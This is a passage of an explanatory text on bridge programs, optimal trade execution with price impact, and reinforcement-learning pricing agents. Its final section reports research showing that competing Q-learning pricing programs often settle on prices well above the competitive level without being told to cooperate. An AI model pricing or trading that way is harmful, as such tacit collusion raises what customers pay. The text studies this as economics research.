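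Bridge is easier still with all four hands face up, a version that players call *double dummy*. Many programs choose their cards by solving this easier game repeatedly, a method called *perfect information Monte Carlo sampling*:

1. Deal the unseen cards at random, in a way that fits the auction and the play so far.
2. For each card the program could play, work out how many tricks would follow if everybody saw all the cards and played perfectly.
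3. Repeat for many random deals and play the card with the best average.

David Levy proposed the method in 1989. Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB put it into practice and extended it to bidding, according to *GIB* (2011). GIB was fast because its solver treats low cards as interchangeable when their exact rank cannot matter. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* (2025) used the same idea to solve every double-dummy ending with 28 cards left. The results for all 200 quadrillion distinct endings fit in 1.4 tebibytes and form the largest endgame database for any game. Even a perfect double-dummy solver doesn't solve the declarer's problem, because it assumes all four hands are visible and the declarer sees only two.

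### A guess that the solver always gets right

In an example that Cazenave and Ventos take from Ginsberg, South, the declarer, has the ace, 9, 8 and 6 of spades, and the dummy has the king, jack, 10 and 7. Between them the two hands also have the ace, king and queen of every other suit, so they take all 13 tricks unless they lose one to the queen of spades. If West has the queen, South can lead a low spade towards the dummy and play the jack when West plays low. If East has it, South can lead the jack from the dummy and let it win when East plays low. Either play loses a trick if the queen is on the other side, so South has to guess and will be right about half the time.

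The solver is given the queen's location in each random deal and always plays the right way, so every deal yields 13 tricks and the program rates success at 100%. Ian Frank and David Basin called this error *strategy fusion* in 1998, because the calculation combines different strategies for different deals into one that no real declarer could follow.

It can lose many points in the auction. Under the usual scoring, a no-trump contract for all 13 tricks earns 1,520 points if it succeeds and loses 50 if it falls one short. A contract for 12 tricks earns 1,020 with the extra trick and 990 without it. If the guess for the queen is even, the higher contract averages 735 and the lower one 1,005. A program that relies on the solver compares 1,520 with 1,020 and bids too high.

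The solver also places no value on information. Cazenave and Ventos note that the best play is to cash winners in other suits first, to learn more about how the defenders' cards lie. If South could work out how many of the five missing spades each defender started with, and then assumed that the one with more spades held the queen, the guess would be right about 67% of the time. The solver rates both this plan and an immediate guess at 100%. QMDP makes the same mistake by assuming that a hidden state is about to become visible.

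The method also treats opponents as if they knew things they don't. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) describes a game in which the first player can either leave and lose 0.6 or play rock-paper-scissors. Playing is worth 0 on average, but in each sample the solver lets the second player see the first player's choice, so it values playing at −1 and recommends leaving. In a bridge example from Cazenave and Ventos, the program throws away a king because the defender's ace would always capture it. A real defender, who could not see the king, might have held back the ace.

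### When a good plan depends on positions elsewhere

Frank and Basin identified a further flaw, *non-locality*, which remains even if the program makes the same play in all the deals it can't tell apart. Suppose three deals are equally likely and the defenders, who can see all the cards, will lead either a heart or a club. After a heart, the declarer can choose a play that wins only in deal 1 or one that wins in deals 2 and 3. After a club, the declarer can win only in deal 1.

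A program that judges each position separately will respond to a heart lead with the play that wins in two of the three deals. The defenders then lead a heart in deal 1 and a club in deals 2 and 3, and the declarer never wins. The other response looks worse, but it wins a third of the time because it makes deal 1 safe against both leads. The program's error was to keep the original odds after a heart lead, even though these defenders would lead a heart only in deal 1. Poker programs have the same problem when they try to solve the rest of a hand in isolation.

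Cazenave and Ventos's *αμ search* avoids the error by postponing the choice. For each position, it lists the sets of deals that the declarer's possible plans would win and drops any set contained in another. When the defenders can choose between two leads, it pairs each plan for one lead with each plan for the other and keeps only the deals that both plans win. In the example, one pairing wins deal 1 and the other wins nothing, so the search finds the right plan. It does this for a few cards ahead, then relies on the double-dummy solver.

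The search brought small gains when Cazenave and Ventos tested it on 500 deals of three no trump that were neither too easy nor hopeless. With 20 random deals per decision, looking three of the declarer's cards ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 60.2% to 62.0%. With 40 random deals, it rose from 62.4% to 63.2%. These gains are nine and four more contracts made, which could be luck, and doubling the number of random deals helped more. The deeper search also took about 13 times as long per card, and it still assumes that the defenders see every card.

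Arjonilla and colleagues instead play each sample forward for several moves before using the solver. Their program then solves the small game it has built with a method that bases each player's choices only on what that player knows. They prove that looking further ahead never increases the number of information sets with strategy fusion, and that looking all the way to the end of the game removes strategy fusion entirely. They tested the method on other games with hidden information, including Battleship and a form of chess, but not on bridge.

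### The NooK challenge

*Optimizing αμ* (2021) placed the best bridge programs closer to good amateurs than to professionals, partly because of strategy fusion and non-locality. In March 2022 the French company NukkAI, where Ventos works, tested its program NooK against eight world champions in Paris. According to Brogan's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, the champions played 800 deals in 80 sets of ten. Each champion played as declarer against two robot defenders, and NooK then played against the same robots. NooK did better in 67 of the 80 sets, about six standard errors above an even split, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

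But the contest left out the parts of bridge that involve a partner or an opponent who adapts. It had no auction, the contract was always three no trump, the dummy had no decisions to make, and the defenders were programs that followed fixed rules. Fixed opponents can count as part of the environment, so NooK faced a POMDP in which the defenders' cards were the hidden state and each card they played was an observation.

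Learning the defenders' habits helps in such a problem. A program that always plays its low cards in the same order reveals how many it has, whereas a human expert can vary the order when the information would help the declarer more than the partner. Relying on opponents' habits is risky if they can change them. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, tested programs that infer hidden information from an opponent's actions in two small games. The inference raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice, because an opponent could choose actions that misled the programs.

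Noam Brown, co-creator of Libratus and Pluribus, objected to headlines that said AI had beaten the champions at bridge. He pointed out that NooK did not bid, which he called the hardest part, and that adaptable people are much harder to play with than a fixed program (Vanian, 2022, *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*).

Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London, whose research underlies NooK, called the result a fundamental breakthrough for "white box" AI, meaning systems whose reasoning people can follow. The defenders were also respectable opponents that had won many computer competitions. Bridge players who reviewed the deals found some where NooK had clearly chosen the better plan, although they suspected that it also benefited from the robots' predictability. Brown was right about the headlines, but the result is still strong evidence that NooK was the better declarer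 against those defenders. It is not evidence of how NooK would do with a partner.

### Programs that bid

The usual test for a bidding program is a match against WBridge5, a program by Yves Costel that has won the world computer championship six times. In *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*, Kita, Koyamada and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly small neural network to choose among the 35 possible bids, pass, double and redouble. They first trained it to imitate the bidding in a million deals that followed Standard American, a common human system. They then improved it through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which helps keep training from cycling through the same strategies.

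Over 1,000 games, the network beat WBridge5 by an average of 1.24 International Match Points (IMPs) a deal, with a standard error of 0.19. Earlier programs had won by 0.25 to 0.85 IMPs a deal. IMPs compress the difference in score between two tables. Making three no trump when the other table falls one trick short is worth 10 IMPs, and a lead of 1.24 a deal adds up to about 30 over a 24-deal match.

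Without the imitation stage, the network never overtook WBridge5. An earlier team had reported success from self-play alone, but Kita and colleagues could not reproduce it, even after adjusting many settings and doubling the training. In the example with two low bids, a beginner has little reason to send a signal that its partner ignores, or to listen to a partner whose bids mean nothing. Human conventions provide a way out of that poor equilibrium, which may be part of why the imitation stage helped so much.

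The network's training reward came from a double-dummy solver, which replaced the play of the cards with a calculation that assumes every player can see all four hands. It therefore treated a contract that depends on guessing who holds a queen as certain to succeed, as the sampling programs did. The defenders also see every card in this calculation, so the errors partly offset each other, but they don't necessarily cancel.

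*Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* exaggerates in saying that bidding has seen "virtually no progress" since the 1990s, given the growing margins over WBridge5. However, those margins are weak evidence of expert play. Kita and colleagues themselves suspect that WBridge5 has become too easy a benchmark, and the program may have struggled to interpret a network's bids because their learned meanings were undocumented.

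More recent results show how much bidding knowledge matters. In September 2026 Li and colleagues tested programs that used search methods a language model had written and refined to work across many games. In bridge, two copies of each program played as partners against two copies of WBridge5. Programs that searched with rules of thumb, also written by the language model, averaged between 10% and 16%, counting a draw as half a win. Programs that searched with neural networks scored about 5%.

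The rule-based programs won more deals than the neural ones but lost more points, roughly 2,000 a deal compared with 1,300. Most of the difference came from one of the five versions. Its rules rewarded bids in a suit without an upper limit, so it kept bidding up to contracts it could not make and lost more than 5,000 points a deal. The best version, at its best setting, scored 37% and lost 439 points a deal.

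Search helped these programs beat versions of themselves that bid without looking ahead, but it could not make up for their poor estimates of a hand's value. Kita and colleagues' network, which was two years older and trained only for bridge, bid far better.

### Robots and people at the same table

On the website Bridge Base Online (BBO), many people play the same deals, usually with robots in the other seats, and BBO's robots later replay those deals. BBO's *GIB vs Ben vs Humans* compares the robots' and people's scores from one month's events. The scores are percentages, and an average player gets 50.

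| Event | Human players | Advanced GIB | Big Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Sunday tournament | 17,549 | 61.6%, rank 2,129 | 60.3%, rank 2,683 |
| Zenith, with a stronger field | 1,783 | 54.2%, rank 541 | 55.8%, rank 407 |
| Stars & Platinum, declarer play only | 644 | 56.6%, rank 57 | 53.3%, rank 165 |

Advanced GIB descends from Ginsberg's program and simulates possible outcomes when a decision is close. Big Ben is an improved version of Ben, a robot that learned from human games. According to BBO (2024), Ben's card play does not use double-dummy analysis, so it avoids the usual source of strategy fusion. It still did worse than Advanced GIB in declarer play, and the original Ben scored exactly 50% in the Stars & Platinum event. Strategy fusion may therefore harm a program's results less than weaknesses in other parts of its play.

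The ranks understate the robots' skill in one way and overstate it in another. Each robot's score is an average over many replays (120 in the Zenith event), while each person played once, so some weaker players will have finished above the robots through luck. But in almost all of BBO's premium games, a human's partner and opponents are copies of Advanced GIB, so Advanced GIB replays the deals with a partner that bids exactly as it does.

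People can learn to exploit these tables too. In February 2026 Josh Rosenbluth won a robot tournament with 2,066 entrants. In Jessy (2026), *Josh Rosenbluth Wins the Spring 2026 NABC Robot Individual*, he says his results improved once he adopted strategies that work specifically against robots. They let him compete with experts who, he says, are far better than him when everyone at the table is human. Like NooK, he had found a good response to fixed programs, which is a different skill from playing well against people.

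As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown a program beating leading pairs at the whole game, including the auction and defence. This may be due more to a lack of effort than to a limit on what AI can do, since Ataraxos has already beaten the previous best program at dou dizhu, another card game with partners. A convincing bridge match would need human opponents who could ask what the program's bids meant and adapt over many deals.

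### Partners who learned different conventions

Two copies of a program could win such a match even if the program is a poor partner for anyone else. Self-play rewards any code that both copies share. In the example with two low bids, one training run might settle on the lower bid for "nine tricks" and another on the higher one. Each pair of copies would average 260, and a mixed pair would average 50. South should act on the bid if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that North uses the same code, and ignore the bid if it thinks the chance is between 40% and 60%.

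Researchers have studied this problem mostly in Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or number in another player's hand, and experienced players also infer more from why their partner chose it. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures the value of this extra meaning. For each card played, it computes how likely the card was to fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. It then subtracts the actual failure rate.

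When two people played together, their cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. For people with AI partners, the gap was 16.4 points. Picking the safest card based on the literal information would not fully explain the human pairs' result, because that card would have failed 15.6% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the cards they chose.

How often people's risky plays failed depended heavily on their partner. In games with three different programs, the calculated risk of these plays was similar, between 38% and 41%. With a program that chose its hints by reasoning about which action they should prompt, people's cards failed 14.4% of the time, compared with 34.4% with a program that did not reason about intent. Two people supplied more than half of the human plays, but the contrast also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same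 person's results with different programs.

Pairs of programs had a gap of −0.6 points. These programs followed written rules and mostly played cards that were certain to succeed, so the figure does not measure what happens to conventions learned through self-play. Fukushima and colleagues cite earlier research showing that self-play programs with excellent Hanabi scores often fail with partners trained separately.

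One remedy, called *Other-Play*, trains programs as if each partner might have different labels for interchangeable things, such as the colours in Hanabi. This prevents them from relying on an arbitrary code. If the two low bids were interchangeable, a pair trained this way would settle for a safe 175 instead of the 260. Fukushima and colleagues report that Other-Play programs scored higher with people than ordinary self-play programs did.

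Bridge players have a better remedy, because they can agree on a system before they play. A program can learn a published human system, as Kita and colleagues' network did at the start of its training. But playing with copies of itself could then have changed what its bids meant, and its matches against WBridge5 did not test it with a human partner.

The program also has to explain its bids to opponents. BBO's Ben learned GIB's bidding system and uses GIB's explanations, which can be wrong when the two programs would bid differently. Brogan reports that NooK's developers planned to work on bidding next and to test whether a white-box program could explain the auction to other players.

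## Trading in financial markets: when the price responds to the trader

A fund that sells a large block of shares usually doesn't know who is buying them, but it can expect the price to fall as it sells, an effect traders call *price impact*. The price falls because other people react to the sale, and they may react differently if the fund changes how it sells. Most models of trading leave this out by treating price impact as a fixed cost, which turns the sale into a single-agent problem.

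### Selling a large block of shares

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, set out the standard model. A fund has X shares to sell by a deadline and divides the time into periods. In period k it sells n_k shares and has x_k left. *Temporary impact* lowers the price of the current order only, because the order uses up the best offers from buyers and new offers soon replace them. *Permanent impact* lowers the market price for the rest of the sale. In the simplest version, both are proportional to the size of the order, and the expected cost is

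c Σ n_k² + γ Σ n_k x_k, summing over the periods,

where c measures temporary impact and γ permanent impact. The second term equals ½γ(X² − Σ n_k²), so a fund that sells in many small orders pays about ½γX² whatever its schedule. The price also moves at random. If these movements have a standard deviation of σ per period, the variance of the total cost is σ² Σ x_k², because only the shares that the fund still holds are at risk.

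Suppose a fund has 100,000 shares, c is 0.000001 dollars and there is no permanent impact. Selling everything at once costs 0.000001 × 100,000², or 10,000 dollars. Ten orders of 10,000 shares cost 100 dollars each, or 1,000 dollars in all, but the fund then holds some shares for longer. In the table, the price is assumed to move with a standard deviation of 10 cents per period, and the fund places its first order immediately.

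| Schedule | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | $10,000 | $0 |
| Two equal orders | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Five equal orders | $2,000 | $11,000 |
| Ten orders, each a third of what is left, then the rest | $2,000 | $8,900 |
| Ten orders, falling from 15% of the block to 7% | $1,060 | $14,700 |
| Ten equal orders | $1,000 | $16,900 |

Selling a third of the remainder each time is better than placing five equal orders, because it costs the same and carries less risk. Almgren and Chriss derive the schedules that have the lowest expected cost for each level of risk. Near the cheapest of these schedules, a small extra cost greatly reduces risk. In the example, selling slightly faster at the start costs an extra 60 dollars and cuts the standard deviation by about 2,100. A cautious seller's best speed depends on its aversion to risk, the size of the impact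 and the volatility of the price. If the deadline is far away, the seller finishes most of the sale well before it.

This is an MDP whose state consists of the time, the shares left and the current price. The best schedule does not depend on the price, because past changes do not help to predict future ones, so the fund can fix the whole schedule in advance. Almgren and Chriss also considered the case where recent price changes do help, and found that the gain from using them is small and does not grow with the size of the sale. If a company will announce its earnings at a known time, the fund should follow one schedule until the announcement and choose another afterwards. For unexpected events, they advise watching the market and reacting quickly.

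### When a fixed impact is good enough

A *price taker* is a trader whose orders are too small to move the price. Prices are then an exogenous input, like demand in restocking, and the trader can test any policy on past prices. Larger traders move the price, but a model with a fixed price impact can still work well if each order is a small part of total trading, many anonymous traders are on the other side, and the impact stays stable over time.

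*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) quotes the economist Fischer Black's description of a market in which the price responds to the trader. Investors can trade small amounts immediately at very close to the current price. They can trade large amounts near that price if they trade slowly, or immediately at a premium or discount that grows with the size of the order.

The model allows other traders to react. Almgren and Chriss explain price impact by saying that people notice the selling and lower their bids. But the model requires these people to react to a new schedule by the same rule as to the old one, so that they can count as part of the environment, like opponents with fixed strategies.

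Records of real trades give this assumption some support. Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa studied eight years of trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and found that the average impact of a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size in all the liquid stocks they examined. An order four times as large therefore moves the price about twice as far. This contradicts the straight-line version of the model, but such a regular pattern helps a fund estimate the cost of an ordinary order. It is still an average over the strategies traders were using at the time, and a seller whom others recognise may move the price by a different amount.

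### Why orders move prices

Kyle's model explains why trades move the price. An insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth, while noise traders buy and sell at random, independently of that value. Market makers trade with both but see only the total of their orders. Competition forces them to set the price at the share's expected value given that total, so they break even on average. The insider profits at the expense of the noise traders, whose orders hide the insider's.

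Suppose market makers raise the price by λ for each share of net buying. An insider who sees a gap d between the value and the price, and buys x shares, expects a profit of

x(d − λx).

The best order is d/(2λ), which closes half the gap on average. But λ also depends on the insider's strategy, because the market makers have to judge how much of the buying comes from someone who knows the value. Kyle shows that exactly one pair of linear rules is consistent on both sides, and that it gives

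λ = σ_v/(2σ_u),

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the share's value and σ_u that of the noise traders' total order.

If these are 2 dollars and 10,000 shares, the price moves by 0.0001 dollars for each share of net buying. An insider who sees a gap of 2 dollars buys 10,000 shares, which raises the price by 1 dollar on average, and expects to earn 10,000 dollars. Buying 15,000 shares would raise the price by 1.50 dollars on average and reduce the expected profit to 7,500 dollars. The market makers' rule is also right, because the insider's orders vary as much as the noise traders'. When the market makers see net buying of 10,000 shares, their best estimate is therefore that the insider bought 5,000, which implies a gap of 1 dollar, so they raise the price by 1 dollar.

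In Kyle's model, the noise traders' orders disguise the insider's, so the insider does not need to randomise, unlike a poker player, who has to bluff at random to hide a strong hand.

Suppose a pension fund, one of the noise traders, buys 10,000 shares and this raises the price by 1 dollar. If the other noise traders become more active and σ_u doubles, the same order raises the price by only 50 cents. If market makers become certain that nobody has inside information, the same order has no effect on the price.

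The fund's own policy can also change its impact. Suppose it starts trading in every session, adding random orders with a standard deviation of 10,000 shares to the existing noise. Once the market makers have learned this, λ falls from 0.0001 to about 0.00007. If the fund still used its old estimate, it would overstate its costs by 41%.

This dependence may not be visible in past data. Kyle extends the model to a series of auctions, in which the insider trades gradually to avoid revealing too much at once. As the time between auctions shrinks, the price approaches a random walk and the impact per share becomes constant. A statistician with records from this market would find random price changes and a stable impact, much as Almgren and Chriss assume. A good fit to past trades is therefore weak evidence that impact would stay the same under a new policy.

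### When others know that someone must sell

In Kyle's model, a fund that sells shares for reasons unrelated to their value gets a better price if market makers know about the sale and the reason in advance. An unexpected sale of 20,000 shares lowers the price by $2, but market makers who expect the sale allow for it and don't change the price.

Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen reach the opposite conclusion in *Predatory Trading* (2005). They assume that only a limited number of large traders can take the other side of a forced sale. These traders first sell alongside the distressed seller, then buy after the price has fallen further.

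Suppose every 1,000 shares sold permanently lowers the price by 1 cent, and every 1,000 bought raises it by 1 cent. A fund that must sell 100,000 shares drives the price from 50 dollars to 49 and receives 49.50 on average. A predator who knows about the sale first borrows and sells 50,000 shares at an average of 49.75, which lowers the price to 49.50. The fund then sells at an average of 49.00, which lowers the price to 48.50. The predator buys back its 50,000 shares at an average of 48.75, which raises the price to 49. The predator makes 50,000 dollars, and the fund receives 50,000 dollars less than it would have without the predator.

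The predator's sales and purchases cancel out, so all its profit comes from knowing what the fund will do next. If the predator thought the fund was equally likely to buy or sell, it would expect to make nothing. A schedule of equal orders is best when price impact is fixed, but predators can easily recognise it. Spreading the orders over a longer time also gives them more opportunity to act.

Predators can also cause the sale they profit from. If a fund bought shares with borrowed money, a fall in their price may lead its lenders to demand repayment, which forces it to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite press reports that some trading partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, sold assets they expected the fund would have to sell.

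Whether predictability helps or hurts a trader therefore depends on how many others compete to take the other side. Hendrik Bessembinder and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a large oil fund that had to replace its expiring futures contracts on dates it published in advance. On those dates, the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower than usual, and more traders offered to take the other side. This is good evidence against predation in a busy market where everyone knows why the fund is trading. A distressed fund in a thin market is in a different position, because it has to sell right away while buyers have reason to wait.

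### What trading programs assume about everyone else

Programs that learn to trade need a market to practise in, and its design determines what they can learn about other traders. Most practice markets are based on an exchange's *order book*, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. A *limit order* adds an offer to the book at a stated price, where it waits for someone to accept it. A *market order* trades at once with the best offers in the book.

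The simplest approach is to replay past data. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (Zimmer and Costa, 2025) reviews 23 works on market making, most of which used historical data. A replay can show how a large order uses up the recorded offers, but not how other traders would have changed their orders in response, since they never saw the program's orders. Zimmer and Costa instead generate the order book at random, with bursts of activity and changing volatility, and treat the problem as an explicit MDP.

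In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) test a program in three markets of simulated traders who follow rules. The program must sell a position within 150 seconds and can change its orders every 15 seconds. The first market contains only noise traders. The second adds *tactical* traders, who sell when the order book contains more offers to sell than to buy, and buy when it contains fewer. The third also includes a trader who buys or sells steadily throughout. The table shows results for a sale of 60 units, in markets where about 100 units change hands. Prices are in ticks, the smallest possible price step, relative to the highest price a buyer was offering at the start.

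| Market | One limit order at the start | Ten equal limit orders | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −1.09 | −1.40 | −0.72 |
| Noise and tactical traders | −3.36 | −0.96 | −0.25 |
| Noise, tactical and steady traders | −2.51 | −1.45 | 0.23 |

With only noise traders, showing the whole order at the start works better than splitting it equally. Showing it all becomes the worst choice once tactical traders can react, because they see the large offer and start selling. The learned policy holds back much of its position. In the last market, it also infers from recent orders whether the steady trader is buying or selling, and delays selling to get a better price if that trader is buying.

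Cheridito and Weiss call the steady trader "strategic", but it follows a fixed timetable and never adapts. Its direction is a hidden state, so the program's problem is a POMDP rather than a game. The same is true of the market-making problem in their *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the strategic traders follow a running average of the imbalance between buy and sell offers.

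*Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator in which the rates at which orders arrive depend on how many offers are already waiting. These rates are estimated from trading in France Télécom shares between 2010 and 2012. When an order buys everything available at the lowest price, the midpoint between the best offers on each side rises by 0.80 ticks on average, then typically falls by about 0.10 ticks at the next event. The program learned to trade at lower cost than standard methods in this simulated market. The simulated traders react realistically to an empty queue, but they react as real traders did to one another in 2010–2012, and they never learn to recognise the program.

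### Markets in which everyone learns

In *ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025), every participant except the noise traders learns. A buyer must acquire 1,000 shares over 20 rounds, while an informed trader and a group of market makers pursue their own rewards.

As a check, Cheridito and colleagues first left out the buyer. When they restricted the other learners to linear rules like those in Kyle's model, the price moved towards the share's true value, closing half of any gap within four rounds. With 20 market makers and unrestricted neural networks, the price often stayed far from the true value. They claim only that repeating the training produces similar behaviour, not that they have found a Nash equilibrium.

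They then compared several ways of buying, including the best schedule for a fixed path of impact, which they calculated from Kyle's equilibrium. When the other learners used linear rules, this schedule cost more than equal orders in all 12 settings. On average, the buyer paid 48% above the opening price with this schedule and 32% above it with equal orders. These costs are far higher than in real markets, partly because the price opened 30% below the true value in half the settings.

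The result is weaker evidence against fixed-impact models than it may seem. In the paper's single-agent model, equal orders are the best schedule if impact is constant and permanent and the buyer has no reason to hurry. The calculated schedule failed because it relied on a detailed forecast of impact that was wrong for this market. The simpler assumption of constant impact would have led to equal orders, which did better.

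Learning alongside the others did not help the buyer either. In 2 of the 12 settings it never bought anything, and in the other 10 it paid more than it would have with equal orders. Cheridito and colleagues conclude that the other learners had adapted to exploit it.

They also froze the others' policies and retrained the buyer alone, which turns the game back into a single-agent problem. They call this approach superior when the others use unrestricted networks, but it beat equal orders in only six of 12 settings, including all four in which the buyer's reward depended only on the cost of buying. In the other eight, the reward also penalised the buyer for leaving shares unbought for long, but the comparison did not include this penalty.

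ABIDES-MARL's last experiment removed the informed trader, and the market makers quickly raised their prices for a buyer who had to buy. Kyle's model predicts that orders have no impact on the price when nobody has private information. The difference probably comes from the market makers' rewards. Kyle's market makers set the price at the share's expected value. In ABIDES-MARL, each market maker's reward depends on how its price compares with the average of all their prices, so as a group they lose nothing if that average is far too high. The market makers might also learn to keep prices high together, as rival sellers' pricing algorithms can.

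### Training against the worst market

A market maker earns the difference between its buying and selling prices, but loses money if the price moves against the shares it holds. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (Yang and Xu, 2026) trains a market maker against an adversary whose reward is the market maker's loss. Before each round of training, the adversary chooses the price trend, how often orders arrive, how much they cluster and how far each trade moves the price, all within fixed limits. This resembles the game against "nature" in a robust POMDP, although real traders seek their own profit and do not care whether a particular market maker loses.

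Yang and Xu tested four training methods in 19 simulated markets and compared their average results in the worst 10% of cases. An earlier method, which trained the program against an adversary that controlled some conditions, beat training under random conditions in only nine markets. Training against the worst case had focused the program on a few bad markets and left it less prepared for others. Yang and Xu's new method, whose adversary controlled more conditions, beat the earlier one in all 19 markets and random training in 18.

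However, the new method gave the adversary more conditions to control and also gave the market maker a neural network with memory. The market maker receives only the time and its own holdings as input, so memory can help it infer the hidden conditions from changes in its holdings. The new market maker also did much better in the ordinary market, where its average in the worst 10% of cases was 14.6, compared with 9.4 for random training and 8.2 for the earlier method. That market has no clustered orders or price impact, so much of the gain may come from the memory rather than the tougher adversary. The comparison did not include random training with the same network, which would have separated the two effects.

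### What live trading can and cannot settle

None of these simulations shows how a program would do in a live market. Simulated traders that follow written rules don't detect when another trader exploits them, and those that learn adapt only within the rewards and strategies that researchers gave them. A live competitor can buy better data, change its aims or stop trading.

JPMorgan began using learned policies for real orders in 2017 and the Royal Bank of Canada did so in 2020, but they have published little about the results. A fair test would assign orders to the old and new programs at random, as Amazon did with products, but price movements make small savings hard to detect. In the example with ten equal orders, the expected cost is 1,000 dollars and the standard deviation is 16,900. A fund would need about 228,000 such orders for each program to detect a 10% saving at two standard errors.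 Subtracting the movement of the whole market reduces the noise, much as a correction for luck does in poker.

Even a clear result would apply only at the scale of the trial and to competitors as they behaved at the time. A program that saves money on 1% of a fund's orders may lose that advantage when it handles all of them and other traders learn to recognise it.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how a sensible rule can fail when the market responds to it. According to the report by two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a fund used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule is sensible if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-speed traders bought some of the contracts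 and rapidly traded them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. These trades raised the volume but added little demand, so the program sold faster as the price fell.

The index futures lost about 5% within a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The exchange disputed how much this one order contributed to the crash, and American prosecutors later charged another trader with helping to cause it by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

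## Pricing against rivals: learners that treat each other as part of the environment

A shop that sets prices has to consider its rivals as well as its customers. If the rivals kept to a fixed rule, the shop could record their latest prices in the state and solve an MDP. A learning program can try to find good prices without knowing the rule, by testing different prices and seeing what they earn. When several sellers use such programs, each program faces rivals whose pricing rules change as they learn. In experiments, their prices often end up well above the competitive level, although nobody told the programs to cooperate.

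### Why high prices can last

Suppose two sellers with the same costs offer identical goods, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. If the sellers compete only once, either can take every customer by charging a penny less than a rival whose price is above cost, so in equilibrium both charge roughly what the goods cost them. If the goods differ a little, as two brands of coffee do, a seller keeps some customers when a rival undercuts it. The equilibrium price is then above cost but below the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit.

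Sellers who meet repeatedly can do better. Suppose the monopoly profit is 1 per period, and two sellers both charge the monopoly price until one undercuts, after which both charge cost forever. Each seller earns 1/2 per period while the price stays high, for a discounted total of ½/(1 − γ), whereas a seller who undercuts earns almost 1 once and nothing afterwards. Undercutting therefore gains nothing if the discount factor γ is at least 1/2. At γ = 0.95, keeping the price high is worth 10, compared with almost 1 for undercutting. With n sellers the condition becomes γ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is γ ≥ 0.8 for five sellers.

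A seller that treated its rival's high price as fixed would undercut it every time, but it would hold its price if its model included the rival's reaction. Holding the price also depends on the sellers not knowing which period is the last. If both knew, they would undercut in that period, so they would have nothing to lose by undercutting in the one before, and so on back to the start.

This is a general-sum game with many equilibria. Charging cost in every period is one of them, and patient sellers can sustain any price between cost and the monopoly level. The theory does not predict which of these prices two sellers will reach. Many economists reserve the word *collusion* for high prices sustained by the threat of punishment, and call it *tacit* if the sellers never communicate.

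### Q-learning against another learner

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, finds a policy for an MDP without knowing the transition probabilities. The program keeps a table of action values Q(s, a), much like the one in ACAS X, but estimates them from experience. When action a in state s brings a reward r and leads to state s′, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], taking the best action a′ in s′.

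The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Suppose α is 0.15, γ is 0.95 and a seller values a price cut at 6.40. It makes the cut, earns 0.41 and reaches a state whose best action it values at 6.00. The new estimate of the cut's value is 0.41 + 0.95 × 6.00 = 6.11, so the seller moves the entry 15% of the way from 6.40 to 6.11, which gives 6.36. The program also has to explore, so it picks some prices at random, usually fewer as time goes on.

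In an MDP, the table converges to the true values if the program tries every action in every state often enough and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof relies on fixed transition probabilities. But a seller's next state includes its rival's next price, which comes from the rival's own table, and that table changes as the rival learns. Adding the rival's whole table to the state could in principle restore the Markov property, but the seller sees only prices. No theorem guarantees that two such learners will converge, or that they will be in equilibrium if they do. In zero-sum self-play, as in matching pennies, learners can cycle through strategies without ever converging.

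Researchers can still check the outcome once both sellers stop learning. Each seller then faces a fixed rule again, so its problem is an ordinary MDP, and a computer can find its best response.

### What two Q-learners did

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each customer buys one of two similar products or neither, and seller 1's share of customers is

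e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. Each unit costs 1. In the one-shot equilibrium both sellers charge 1.47 and earn 0.22 per period. If both charged the monopoly price of 1.93, each would earn 0.34. A seller who then cut its price to 1.66 would earn 0.41 for one period, while its rival's profit would fall to 0.20.

The sellers chose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and remembered only the previous period's two prices. That gives 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries. In the main version, they still chose about two-thirds of their prices at random to explore after 100,000 periods, and 2% after a million. A session ended when neither seller's policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

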